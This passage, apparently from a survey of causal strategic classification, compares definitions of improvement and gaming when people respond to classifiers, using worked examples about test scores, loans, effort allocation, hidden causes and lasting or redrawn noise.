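- *Improvable* features, such as education, where a change raises or lowers the true outcome.
- *Manipulable* features, such as social media presence, which people can change without changing the outcome.

The separate class for immutable features is useful because an ancestor that nobody can change can't be a route to improvement. The other two classes depend on the effect of changing a feature, not its position in the graph, so if lost rest cancelled the effect of practice, practice would be manipulable despite being an ancestor. But each feature gets the same class for everybody, so practice that helps only up to two units fits neither.

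Chen and colleagues do not address how to sort features into classes, and they treat any changeable feature whose effect is unknown as manipulable. This is cautious, but an employer who isn't sure whether practice helps would then discourage it.

Even experts can find it hard to decide which class a feature belongs to. Chen and colleagues list education as improvable because more of it makes a borrower more likely to repay a loan. Góis and colleagues suggest that education may be a spurious feature, which predicts repayment only because socioeconomic status affects both. A borrower who goes back to college is therefore improving according to the first paper but may be gaming according to the second. If education raises income and income helps people repay, then education is an ancestor of repayment and the first paper is right, but we can't determine from either definition whether education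 raises income.

Once the classes are fixed, Chen and colleagues train a classifier on a weighted sum of two terms. The first is the error rate if agents changed only manipulable features, judged against their original labels. The second is the share of agents who would still be rejected if they changed only improvable features. With too much weight on the second term, the classifier accepts everyone. The second term measures acceptance rather than outcomes, so it tracks improvement only if the changes the classifier rewards are beneficial.

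Keeping any weight on a manipulable feature has a price, which we can work out from their formula for the cheapest response. Suppose a lender gives education a weight of 3 and social media presence a weight of 4. Changing them by $a$ and $b$ costs $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, and acceptance is worth 2. For a borrower who is 5 points short, the options are:

| Features changed | Education | Presence | Cost |
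|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.6 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Presence only | 0 | +1.25 | 1.25 |
| Education only | +1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

The borrower will change both features. If the lender allowed changes only to education, she would still respond, and her education would rise by almost three times as much. A borrower who is 9 points short can get accepted by changing both features at a cost of 1.8, but she would give up if she could change only education, because that would cost 3.

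Changing both features counts as improvement when judged by their position in the graph. It also counts as improvement when judged by its effect on repayment, if education helps people repay. Neither classification reflects that 3.2 of the 5 points came from social media.

### A model that doesn't sort features

In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of which features are causal. They estimate the chance of a good outcome given a person's features, using data on people who haven't responded to a classifier, and assume this relationship still holds after people respond. Under this assumption, if borrowers with certain features repay 80% of the time, someone who changes her features to match theirs will also repay with probability 80%.

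They also assume that higher values of a feature never lower this chance, and that their classifiers never penalise higher values. Together these assumptions rule out harmful responses, so every response either raises the estimated chance or leaves it the same.

Shrivastava and colleagues present this as an advantage, since decision-makers often don't know which features are causal. But the assumption is a strong causal claim, because it treats every feature that helps predict the outcome as a cause. When the applicant with a score of 2 gets the questions, the employer's prediction of her skill rises from 1 to 1.5, although her skill stays the same. That half point would count as improvement under this model.

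This error could be large, because agents in the model put all their effort into whichever feature gives the most credit per unit of cost. If getting the questions has a lower cost than practicing, every applicant who responds will get the questions, and the model will count all of them as having raised their expected skill.

The paper's experiments can't detect the problem, because they simulate people's labels after the response by assuming that the relationship between features and labels doesn't change. On a dataset of American incomes, 2,640 people responded to the classifier and 2,310 of them improved, but we can't infer from this how many real people would have improved. Shrivastava and colleagues say the assumption fits best where features are skills or substantive credentials "rather than mere signals", which is close to saying that the features should be causes. They leave causal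 models that separate improvement from gaming to future work.

### False reports, and six responses compared

The definitions so far assume that when a feature's reported value changes, the feature itself has changed. Zapzalka and colleagues treat *misreporting*, where only the reported value changes, as a separate case. Their main example is Medicare Advantage, an American programme in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients. Some insurers exaggerate diagnoses, at an estimated cost to the government of $50 billion.

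A causal graph can represent misreporting by using separate variables for the true value and the report. Suppose the employer asks applicants whether they took a practice course. Taking the course raises skill and also leads people to report it, so the report is a spurious feature and a false report is gaming. If the employer's graph had a single variable for both, a false report would look like a change to an ancestor of skill, and the position-based definition would classify it as improvement.

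False reports have no effects downstream, and Zapzalka and colleagues use this to estimate how common such reports are. Suppose that in older data, from a time when nobody had a reason to lie, the course raises test scores by 1 point. Applicants who now report taking it score only 0.7 points higher than otherwise similar applicants who don't. If everyone who took the course reports it, and the course helps everyone equally, then 30% of the reports are false.

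The table compares the two definitions on six responses. In the effect-based column, "gaming" means that the response changes only the prediction, and "harm" means that it lowers skill. The fourth row uses the version of the model in which only two units of practice help.

| Response | Feature changed | Verdict by position | Effect on skill | Verdict by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practises one more unit | Practice (ancestor) | Improvement | +1 | Improvement |
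| Gets the questions in advance | Score (descendant) | Gaming | 0 | Gaming |
| Buys a degree | Degree (spurious) | Gaming | 0 | Gaming |
| Practises a third unit when only two help | Practice (ancestor) | Improvement | 0 | Gaming |
| Practises one unit less to look talented | Practice (ancestor) | Improvement | −1 | Harm |
| Reports a course she didn't take | Report (spurious) | Gaming | 0 | Gaming |

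## How an agent's action enters the model

Each response in the table above changes a single feature, so it is easy to decide where to intervene. Real applicants often do several things at once. Someone may practise for a month and also get some of the questions in advance, and both can raise her score. To work out what happens to her skill and her score, we need a rule for how her actions combine with the existing causes.

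Researchers use three such rules. Two are the kinds of intervention introduced earlier. A *replacing intervention* fixes a feature and cuts it off from its causes, while an *additive intervention* only adds an amount to it. Under the third rule, agents can change features only through a separate effort variable, such as hours of practice, which can affect several features.

### Replacing a value or adding to it

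Miller and colleagues use replacing interventions. Yan and colleagues use additive interventions, which keep every equation and add a term:

$$x'_j = g_j(\text{new values of the direct causes of } j,\; u_j) + a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the amount the agent adds to feature $j$. The equation uses the new values of the feature's causes, so any upstream change carries through to feature $j$.

When an agent changes only one feature, the two rules can produce the same result. They differ when an agent changes two features on the same path. Suppose the applicant with average practice and a score of 2 practises one more unit and also adds a point to her score by getting some questions in advance. Under replacing interventions, her practice becomes 1 and her score becomes 3. Under additive interventions, her score becomes 4, because practice contributes a point through skill and the leaked questions contribute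 another. Her expected skill is 2 under both rules.

Additive and replacing interventions can also produce different outcomes. Suppose she wins a scholarship that pays for one unit of practice, and does another unit at her own expense. Additive interventions raise both her practice and her skill by 2. Replacing interventions fix her practice at one unit above its old level, so the scholarship has no effect on it and her skill rises by only 1. Yan and colleagues chose additive interventions because they preserve downstream effects, such as the scholarship's effect on practice.

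Which rule is more realistic depends on what the agent does. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who hires an impostor to sit an exam. This is a replacing intervention on the score, because the score now depends on the impostor's ability and the student couldn't raise it by studying more. Getting three of the twenty questions in advance is closer to an additive intervention, because the student still has to answer the other seventeen herself.

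### The same classifier with two verdicts

The choice of rule can determine whether a classifier leads to improvement. Suppose the employer rewards applicants 1 per point of their score, so that $f = z$. The graph is X → Y → Z with unit effects. An applicant can add $a_X$ to practice and $a_Z$ to the score, at a cost of $(a_X^2 + a_Z^2)/2$.

The agent in Miller and colleagues' 2020 model maximises $f(v + a) - c(a; v)$, which here is

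$$z + a_Z - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_X^2 + a_Z^2)$$

Practice appears in this expression only as a cost, so the agent chooses $(a_X, a_Z) = (0, 1)$. Skill doesn't change, so $I(f) = 0$ and the classifier incentivizes gaming under the formal definition.

With additive interventions and an agent who counts downstream effects, the expression becomes

$$z + a_X + a_Z - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_X^2 + a_Z^2)$$

Practice now earns the agent as much per unit as a direct change to the score, so the agent chooses $(1, 1)$. The score rises by 2, skill rises by 1, and $I(f) = 1$.

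This comparison changes two assumptions at once, namely the kind of intervention and whether the agent counts downstream effects. The table separates them.

| Intervention | Agent ignores downstream effects | Agent counts downstream effects |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | (0, 1), skill unchanged | (1, 0) or (0, 1), skill +1 or unchanged |
| Additive | (0, 1), skill unchanged | (1, 1), skill +1 |

An agent who ignores downstream effects never practises, whichever kind of intervention we use. An agent who counts them but can only replace values has to choose between practising and setting the score directly, because setting the score would erase whatever practice had added to it. Practising one unit and directly raising the score by one point each add 1 to the agent's payoff and subtract 0.5 from it, so the agent is indifferent between improvement and gaming.

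The applicants described earlier took downstream effects into account when they practised just enough to reach a threshold of 3. How much people know about such effects is a separate question.

### Costs that link practice and the score

The 2020 formula can still lead agents to practise for the sake of the score, but the reason has to come from the cost function. Miller and colleagues give an example with the same three equations and $f = z$, in which the cost is

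$$c(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_{11} a_X^2 + 2 C_{12}\, a_X a_Z + C_{22} a_Z^2\right), \qquad C_{11} C_{22} - C_{12}^2 = 1$$

If $C_{12}$ is negative, raising practice and the score together costs less than the total for raising each separately, which economists call *complementarity*. For example, applicants who have practised may find leaked answers easier to memorise.

Let $C_{11} = 1$, $C_{12} = -0.5$ and $C_{22} = 1.25$. At the agent's best response, the gain from a little more of each change equals its cost:

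$$a_X - 0.5\, a_Z = 0, \qquad -0.5\, a_X + 1.25\, a_Z = 1$$

The solution is $a_X = 0.5$ and $a_Z = 1$, so skill rises by 0.5. In general, the agent adds $-C_{12}$ to practice and $C_{11}$ to the score, and $I(f) = -C_{12}$.

Raising the score by one point without practice would cost 0.625. Adding half a unit of practice lowers the total cost to 0.5. The applicant therefore practises because it lowers the cost of changing the score directly, and any benefit that reaches the score through her skill does not affect her decision.

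The result reverses if $C_{12} = 0.5$, which could happen if practising and memorising leaked answers compete for the same evenings. The applicant then cuts her practice by half a unit, and her skill falls by 0.5. The two versions have the same classifier and causal graph, and differ only in the sign of one term in the cost function. Knowing that a classifier uses only a proxy is therefore not enough to show that it leads to gaming.

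### Adding up the effects along every path

With additive interventions, we don't need this device, because the graph links practice to the score. When the equations are linear, one matrix contains all the effects we need. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) call it the contribution matrix in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*.

Let $A_{ij}$ be the direct effect of one unit of variable $i$ on variable $j$, with zero where the graph has no arrow. The equations before and after the response are

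$$x = A^\top x + u, \qquad x' = A^\top x' + u + a$$

where $u$ lists the noise terms and $a$ lists the amounts that the agent adds. The noise is the same in both, so subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta x = A^\top \Delta x + a$$

The change in each variable is the amount the agent adds plus whatever arrives from its direct causes. If we keep substituting this equation into its own right-hand side, we get

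$$\Delta x = a + A^\top a + (A^\top)^2 a + \cdots = T^\top a, \qquad T = I + A + A^2 + \cdots$$

The entry $(A^k)_{ij}$ is the sum of the effects of variable $i$ on variable $j$ along all paths of $k$ arrows, where the effect along a path is the product of its direct effects. A graph without cycles has no path with as many arrows as variables, so the sum over $k$ has finitely many nonzero terms. $T_{ij}$ is the total effect of variable $i$ on variable $j$ over paths of every length.

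Suppose practice also makes applicants familiar with the format of the test, which adds half a point to the score per unit without making them more skilled. With the variables in the order practice, skill, score, the matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1.5 in the top row is the total effect of practice on the score, which is the sum of 0.5 directly and $1 \times 1$ through skill. In the example with lost rest, practice had no effect on skill because the contributions of the two paths, $1$ and $(-1) \times 1$, sum to zero.

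The last column of $T$ lists the effect of each unit of change on the applicant's score, and the middle column lists its effect on her skill. If the employer rewards the score, she has reason to make the changes that raise it most. The employer cares about skill, so the classifier works well as an incentive when those changes also raise her skill.

Yan and colleagues write the same result as $x' = x + Ba$. This is correct only if the matrix $B$ contains total effects, but they also use $B$ for direct effects. If $B$ contained only direct effects, practising in the chain X → Y → Z would appear not to change the score.

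The distinction between the features an agent changes directly and those that change as a result also matters when every feature is a cause. In an example from Efthymiou and colleagues, diet affects cholesterol, which affects the risk of heart disease. A patient can lower both cholesterol and the risk by eating better or by taking medication, but a doctor may prefer the change of diet.

They therefore let the decision-maker mark some features as desirable to act on. They call a response $\beta$-desirable if the direct change to those features is at least $\beta$ times as long as the whole direct change. If the employer marks only practice, this ratio is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, for the applicant who chose $(1, 1)$.

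### When a proxy rewards improvement

How much improvement a proxy produces depends on how strongly it responds to the outcome. Yan and colleagues study the chain X → Y → Z with

$$Y = X + U_Y, \qquad Z = bY + U_Z$$

where $b$ is the number of points that a unit of skill adds to the score. The agent has a budget of 1, so that $a_X^2 + a_Z^2 \le 1$. Under the classifier $f = z$, the agent gains $b\,a_X + a_Z$ and does best by splitting the change between practice and the score in the ratio $b$ to 1. Skill then rises by

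$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{b^2 + 1}}$$

Any classifier can achieve at most 1, which happens when the whole budget goes into practice. If $b = 0.1$, rewarding the score achieves only 0.10, because nearly all of the budget goes into changing the score directly. If $b = 3$, rewarding the score achieves 0.95, even though the classifier still uses only a descendant of skill.

We can learn little from the value of $b$ unless we also know how hard it is to change the score directly. If the employer marked the test out of 100 instead of 10, $b$ would be ten times as large, but each point would also be ten times as easy to fake, so applicants would respond as before. With $b = 0.1$, making each point 30 times as hard to gain directly would raise the improvement from 0.10 to 0.95. Yan and colleagues suggest that universities rely on recommendation letters because it is hard for applicants to get better ones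 without doing better research.

An agent's response also depends on the shape of the cost function. Efthymiou and colleagues prove that when costs are proportional to the amounts changed, an agent can do no better than to put all their effort into the one feature that earns the most per unit of cost. Suppose practice and direct changes to the score cost the same per unit. Applicants then put the whole budget into the score at $b = 0.9$ and into practice at $b = 1.1$, so the improvement jumps from 0 to 1. With Yan and colleagues' squared costs, it would rise only from 0.67 to 0.74. An employer considering a slightly better test could therefore expect a complete change in behaviour or hardly any, depending on whether applicants' costs are proportional or squared.

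### When accuracy and improvement conflict

If every feature is an ancestor of the outcome, accuracy and improvement don't conflict. This is Yan and colleagues' Proposition 1, the result mentioned earlier about predicting from the direct causes. Its proof relies on additive noise, $Y = g_Y(\text{direct causes}) + U_Y$, where $U_Y$ is independent of all the ancestors.

Descendants of the outcome create the conflict between accuracy and incentives because they carry information about the noise, $U_Y$. A score reflects aptitude in a way that hours of practice don't. An employer who uses the score predicts skill more accurately, but also gives applicants a reason to raise their scores without improving their skill. When $U_Y$ varies little from person to person, the score adds little accuracy, so the employer can ignore it and predict skill almost as well.

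Proposition 2 shows that when $U_Y$ varies a lot, the conflict can be severe or almost absent. Its wording seems to describe a single model, but the proof uses two, with different values of $b$. The table uses one set of numbers that fits the proof, with a variance of 10 for both practice and $U_Y$ and 0.0001 for $U_Z$. Predictions based on the score use the score divided by $b$, which puts it on the same scale as skill.

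| $b$ | Prediction uses | Mean squared error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practice only | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Score only | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | Practice only | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | Score only | 0.000001 | 0.995 |

At $b = 0.1$, any linear rule with close to the lowest error must put almost all of its weight on the score, so the employer must choose between an accurate prediction and a good incentive. At $b = 10$, the employer can get both by using the score.

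The errors for the score assume that the employer corrects for the applicants' response. At $b = 0.1$, everyone adds about 0.995 to their score directly, so dividing by $b$ overestimates each applicant's skill by about 9.95. Yan and colleagues' formula for the error leaves this shift out. Since the shift is the same for everyone, the employer can subtract 9.95 from each prediction without affecting incentives. Without that correction, the mean squared error would be about 99.

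For cases in between, Yan and colleagues minimise the error minus a chosen multiple of the improvement. This requires knowing the agents' cost function and the causal graph, which they propose to learn from people's responses.

A proxy can also improve incentives by showing whom a change would help. Suppose the earlier training method, with $Y = \varepsilon X$, suits 60% of applicants and confuses the rest. Everyone starts with between 2 and 3 units of training and can add or remove one. If the employer predicts skill from training alone, the prediction is $0.2X$, and everyone adds a unit. Average skill rises by $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, even though 40% of applicants become less skilled.

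Now suppose the test measures skill exactly. Applicants with positive scores are the ones the method suits, so the employer can reward them for more training and reward applicants with negative scores for less. Every applicant then gains a full unit of skill. Nobody can pass as the other type, because every score is at least 2 away from zero and a budget of 1 can't change its sign. Yan and colleagues use this example to prove that the prediction from direct causes isn't always the best incentive once descendants are available.

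### Effort as a separate variable

Some actions don't correspond to a change in any one feature. An hour of study can raise a student's homework marks and exam marks together. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give effort its own variables for this reason. An agent divides a budget $B$ among several activities, with effort $e_j \ge 0$ on activity $j$. The decision-maker sees only the features

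$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\, e_j\Big)$$

where $\alpha_{ji} \ge 0$ is the contribution of an hour of activity $j$ to feature $i$. Each $f_i$ is an increasing function whose returns stay constant or diminish. The agent chooses the efforts that lead to the highest overall grade.

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example, a teacher grades students on two features, a test score and a homework score. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 to both scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. Studying is the slower way to raise either score alone, but the faster way to raise both. Adding 2 to each takes 60 minutes of studying, compared with 80 minutes split equally between cheating and copying.

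The teacher can use this by choosing the test's share $w$ of the grade. If returns are constant, an hour of studying earns 2, an hour of cheating earns $3w$, and an hour of copying earns $3(1 - w)$. Studying is best when $w$ is between one third and two thirds. If the grade depends on the test alone, students cheat. Two proxies together can therefore reward improvement when neither would alone. An employer might get the same result by combining a test with an interview.

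However, no grading rule that rewards higher marks could lead students to study if an hour of studying added only 1 to each mark. A student could get the same increase with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, then use the remaining 20 minutes to raise the marks further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan define the *substitutability* of an activity as the least total effort, spent on any activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of effort on that activity. If this number is below 1, no rule that rewards higher feature values can induce the activity. If it equals 1, a weighted sum of the features can induce agents to put all their effort into the activity. They also prove that if any such rule can induce a given mixture of activities, some weighted sum of the features can too.

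To apply these results, the decision-maker needs to know the contributions $\alpha_{ji}$, which determine whether any rule can induce the desired efforts, and may also need the functions $f_i$ and the budget to choose the right weights. Kleinberg and Raghavan call knowing how effort affects the features an important assumption. They also let the decision-maker choose which activities are worth encouraging. Their equations contain no outcome, so the judgement that studying is improvement and cheating is gaming has to come from elsewhere, such as a causal graph that includes the outcome.

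This model rules out gaming only if every available form of effort affects the outcome. In the classroom example, two of the three activities are forms of cheating.

When an agent acts through effort variables, it doesn't matter whether an intervention replaces a variable's value or adds to it. Hours of study, for example, have no causes in the graph, so replacing their value removes no causal links, and setting them to 5 is the same as adding 5 to zero. An additive intervention on a feature is equivalent to giving that feature its own effort variable.

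### Acting on causes that nobody sees

Xie and colleagues object that people usually can't change observed features directly. They act instead on things the decision-maker doesn't observe, only some of which affect the outcome. In their diagram, two unobserved variables lead to the one observed feature, but only one of them affects the outcome. They conclude that it is "sometimes meaningless" to ask whether an observed feature is causal, because its value can change for such different reasons.

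A test score can rise through practice or through memorising leaked answers. The score doesn't cause skill, but an employer who knows this still can't tell what a higher score means. If we classify an applicant's response by the feature we saw change, we will call it gaming even when she spent the month practising.

We can reply to this objection by adding effort variables, with practising and memorising drawn as separate variables that both lead to the score. Only practising is an ancestor of skill, so the position-based definition classifies both correctly. The employer still can't observe which one an applicant did without a second feature or an inspection.

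Xie and colleagues also object that causal models let agents set a feature to any value within their reach, with no uncertainty about the result. In their own model, an unqualified person chooses between improving and cheating without knowing what score will follow. An attempt to improve succeeds with probability $q$, and the person's score then follows the distribution for qualified people. If the attempt fails, the person gets a somewhat better score but remains unqualified. The score of someone who cheats also follows the distribution for qualified people, but the decision-maker detects cheating with probability $\epsilon$ and rejects anyone it catches.

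Suppose $q = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, and that the test passes 80% of qualified people and 50% of people who tried to improve but failed. Someone who tries to improve is accepted with probability $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.59$, and someone who cheats is accepted with probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$. If acceptance is worth 1, a person will cheat only if cheating costs at least 0.19 less than trying to improve. If the decision-maker detected only one cheater in ten, cheating would succeed with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and would be the better choice at equal cost.

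This model classifies actions by their possible effects on the outcome, so it doesn't require labeling any feature as causal. It counts an attempt to improve as improvement even if the attempt fails. The effect-based definition can also account for the chance of failure, by averaging over whether the attempt succeeds. On average, an attempt raises the probability of being qualified by 0.3, and cheating doesn't change it.

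### Acting on the outcome itself

In most causal models, agents can't change the outcome directly. Yan and colleagues justify this with the example of a borrower, who can become more likely to repay only through some other change, such as getting a better-paid job. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. Its agents choose a new value of the outcome, and the features change only as a result.

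Their main example is a model of hiring by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury. A worker is either skilled or unskilled, and the employer sees only a noisy test score. Becoming skilled costs a worker $c$, which varies from person to person, and a job pays a wage $w$. A worker becomes skilled if

$$w \left[ P(\text{pass} \mid \text{skilled}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unskilled}) \right] > c$$

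Suppose the wage is 10 and workers' costs of becoming skilled are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If 80% of skilled workers and 30% of unskilled workers pass, becoming skilled raises a worker's expected wage by 5, so half of the workers do it. If the employer lowers the bar until 95% and 75% pass, the gain falls to 2 and 20% of workers become skilled. If the employer instead raises the bar until 30% and 5% pass, the gain falls to 2.5 and 25% become skilled.

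Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on wages and payoffs, an employer who anticipates these decisions ends up with a more skilled workforce than one who only reacts to the current workforce. In the extreme case, a reacting employer who loses nothing by hiring unskilled people would hire everyone, so nobody would have a reason to become skilled. In simulations with a continuous range of skill, anticipating workers' decisions also tended to raise skill but made workers worse off on the whole, a loss that $I(f)$ would not measure.

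The two assumptions about the outcome differ less than they seem to. A worker presumably becomes skilled by practising or studying. If the graph leaves out practice, the effect of practice becomes part of the noise term $U_Y$, and a worker who practises appears to change skill directly. The position-based definition must then count an additive change to the outcome itself as improvement.

The stronger assumption in Somerstep and colleagues' model is that workers can't change their scores in any other way, which rules out gaming. Suppose the questions leak, and an unskilled worker can, at a cost of 1, pass as often as a skilled one. With the original bar, cheating is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7$ to a worker, and becoming skilled is worth $8 - c$. Only workers with costs below 1 would still become skilled, so the share of skilled workers would fall from 50% to 10%.

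## Hidden causes, lasting noise and timing

When a graph leaves out a cause of skill, such as family wealth, that cause's effect becomes part of the noise term $U_Y$. This is harmless if the missing cause affects only skill. But if it also affects a feature the employer uses, the feature is correlated with the noise, and the employer can no longer tell from the prediction how much a change to that feature would raise skill.

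### Hidden common causes

Two small models show how large this error can be. In both, family wealth ($W$) is a *hidden cause*, meaning it affects skill but the employer doesn't observe it. $W$ and $N$ are independent standard normal variables.

In the first model, wealth affects the degree. We can treat the degree as a scale, such as the prestige of the school:

$$S = W + N, \qquad Y = X + W$$

Practice ($X$) is independent of both $W$ and $N$. In the best linear prediction of skill, practice has a weight of 1 and the degree has a weight of $\text{Cov}(S, Y)/\text{Var}(S) = 1/2$, because half of the variation in degrees comes from wealth. An applicant who gets one more point on $S$ therefore raises the prediction by 0.5 without changing their skill.

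In the second model, wealthy families pay for practice time:

$$X = W + N, \qquad Y = X + W$$

If the employer predicts skill from practice alone, the weight on practice is $\text{Cov}(X, Y)/\text{Var}(X) = 3/2$. An applicant who practises one more unit raises the prediction by 1.5 but their skill by only 1. The other 0.5 comes from wealth, because in the employer's records each extra unit of practice goes with half a unit more wealth on average, but practising more because of the classifier doesn't make an applicant wealthier.

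Practising is improvement under both definitions here, since practice is an ancestor of skill and raises it. But a third of the predicted gain doesn't occur, even though the employer predicts skill using only a cause of it.

A hidden cause can even reverse the sign of the employer's weight on practice. Let $W$ now be how difficult an applicant finds the work, and suppose that people who struggle practise more, so that $X = W + N$ and $Y = X - 4W$. Each unit of practice still adds 1 to skill, but the employer's weight on it is now −1. The employer will mark applicants down for practising, and anyone who responds by practising less will become less skilled.

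Adding a spurious feature can reduce the error in the weight on practice. Suppose wealth affects both practice and the degree, each with its own independent noise, and $Y = X + W$ as before. The best prediction from both features is $\tfrac{4}{3}x + \tfrac{1}{3}s$. Using the degree cuts the excess credit for a unit of practice from 0.5 to 0.33, because the prediction relies less on practice as a proxy for unobserved wealth. But it also gives applicants 0.33 for every point they add to the degree.

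More records of the same kind won't reveal the problem. In the second model, practice has a variance of 2, skill has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 3. At least two other models produce exactly the same joint distribution:

- Practice adds 1.5 per unit and there is no hidden cause, so $Y = 1.5X + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 0.5.
- Practice does nothing and a hidden cause $V$ determines both, so $X = \sqrt{2}\,V$ and $Y = (3/\sqrt{2})\,V + \text{noise}$, again with variance 0.5.

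The effect of practice could therefore be 0, 1 or 1.5. An experiment that assigned practice at random would show which is correct, because random assignment removes the arrow from wealth to practice. An *instrument*, something that changes practice and has no other route to skill, can also be used to estimate the effect despite a hidden cause.

A hidden cause doesn't change the position of practice in the graph, so it doesn't affect the position-based verdict if the employer already knows which arrows exist. It does matter for the effect-based definition, and for anyone who tries to infer the arrows from correlations.

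### Noise that lasts and noise that doesn't

The counterfactuals in the earlier sections keep each person's noise the same before and after the response. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) argue in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that this is unrealistic when someone is rejected, makes a change and tries again later. They study recourse, which is advice to rejected people on what to change, and ask whether the classifier will accept the person next time. The same problem arises when we ask about the person's true skill.

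Plečko and colleagues' main example is a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later, after going to office hours. The score depends on office hours and on three hidden conditions: ability, stress and sleep. Ability will be much the same at the second attempt, but stress and sleep may not be. They therefore split the noise into a fixed part, which stays with the person, and a variable part, which is drawn again.

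The earlier applicant with average practice ($x = 0$) and a score of 2 has an expected skill of 1. If her noise lasts, setting $X$ to 1 raises her expected skill to 2. If she draws new noise, her expected skill is $1 + 0 = 1$, because her score gives no information about the new $U_Y$. If half of the variance of $U_Y$ lasts, her expected skill is 1.5.

With new noise, her expected skill would have fallen to 0 without practice. Practice kept it at 1, where it already was, so it looks as if practice did nothing for her. The table compares her with an applicant who has the same practice and a score of −2.

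| Applicant | Noise | Expected skill now | Later, without practice | Later, with one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 2 | Lasts | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score 2 | New | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score −2 | Lasts | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Score −2 | New | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Practice adds 1 in every row, but a before-and-after comparison shows that gain only if the noise lasts. With new noise, the comparison shows no gain for the stronger applicant and a gain of 2 for the weaker one.

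This is a problem for $I(f)$, which subtracts skill before the response from skill after it. Over the whole population, the drifts cancel as long as everyone draws new noise from the same distribution as before. But an employer who follows up only rejected applicants will mostly see people who had low scores, some of whom would have improved anyway. A safer measure subtracts later skill without the response from later skill with it.

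When people respond differently to the same change, the gain depends on whether the noise lasts. In the model where practice amplifies good and bad habits, the applicant with a score of 2 can expect to gain 1 from a unit of practice if her habits last and 0 if she draws new ones. The effect-based verdict is therefore improvement in the first case and no effect in the second.

Some noise is very unlikely to last, such as luck on the day of a test. In Plečko and colleagues' exam, the score is

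$$T = X + 2U_1 - U_2 + U_3$$

where $X$ is 1 for students who go to office hours and 0 for the rest, $U_1$ is ability, $U_2$ is stress and $U_3$ is sleep. The hidden conditions are independent standard normal variables, and the pass mark is 1. Consider a student who skipped office hours and scored 0. The standard counterfactual gives her a score of exactly 1 if she goes, so she is certain to pass. If she keeps her ability but draws new stress and sleep, her chance of passing is 50%. It would be 29% if she skipped office hours again.

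The difference is larger for the job applicant, who was one point short of a threshold of 3. If her aptitude lasts but she has new luck at the second test, one unit of practice raises her chance of passing from 5% to 21%. The earlier calculation, in which a unit of practice brought her score to exactly 3, describes what would have happened if she had practised more before the first test, and is a poor forecast of her next attempt.

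Data from before anyone responds are still useful under conditions that Plečko and colleagues call *post-recourse stability*. Noise must stay the same for every variable that the action doesn't affect. For variables downstream of the action, the fixed part of the noise must stay the same, and the new variable part must come from the same distribution as the old one. The second condition fails if people do better on a repeated test because they are used to it, or if students sleep badly before a resit. In one version of the example, stress rises by 1 on average and sleep falls by 1. The average score is then −1 when everyone goes to office hours, although office hours still add a point to each student's score.

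When the conditions hold, old data are enough to find the distribution of results for everyone who takes the action, but not how closely each person's new result will follow their old one. Finding that requires records of the same people before and after the action, or a range of assumptions about how much stays the same. Plečko and colleagues tried several such assumptions on data from 10,459 applicants for home equity credit. The less they assumed would stay the same, the wider the range of possible results for each applicant.

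### Outcomes that are already settled

A response can change the outcome only if the agent acts before the outcome occurs. An insurer that reports extra diagnoses cannot change whether the patient already had the illness. A driver who installs safety features today can reduce next year's claims but not last year's, even though an insurer may call both "risk".

To represent this, the causal graph needs a separate variable for each date. Let $Y_1$ be skill on the day of the test and $Y_2$ skill on the first day of work. Practice before the test is an ancestor of both, while practice between the test and the first day of work is an ancestor of $Y_2$ only. If the employer wants to know $Y_1$, perhaps because a licence requires a certain standard on that date, practising after the test can't be improvement under either definition. In a graph with a single variable for skill, it would count as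 improvement.

The change also has to last until the outcome is settled. Suppose that by the time people start work, they have forgotten half of what they learned in the week before a test. A unit of practice that week then adds 1 to $Y_1$ and 0.5 to $Y_2$. Or suppose a borrower takes a second job to qualify for a loan and quits as soon as the lender approves it. Income is an ancestor of repayment, but the extra income stops before the first payment is due, so the effect on repayment may be zero.

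Models of strategic classification can be distinguished by their assumptions about timing and noise. The 2016 model evaluates the classifier against each agent's original label, which is correct if the outcome was settled before the agent responded. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) computes a new label from the changed features while keeping the hidden causes fixed, which assumes that the outcome is not yet settled and that the noise lasts.

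### The effect on the people who respond

Even with the right outcome and date, $I(f)$ is hard to estimate because it concerns particular people. The applicants who respond to a threshold are mostly those just below it, and practice may help them more or less than it helps others. Statisticians face the same difficulty with the *effect of treatment on the treated*, the average effect of a treatment on the people who chose to take it. Estimating it requires knowing what would have happened to those people without the treatment, which nobody observes.

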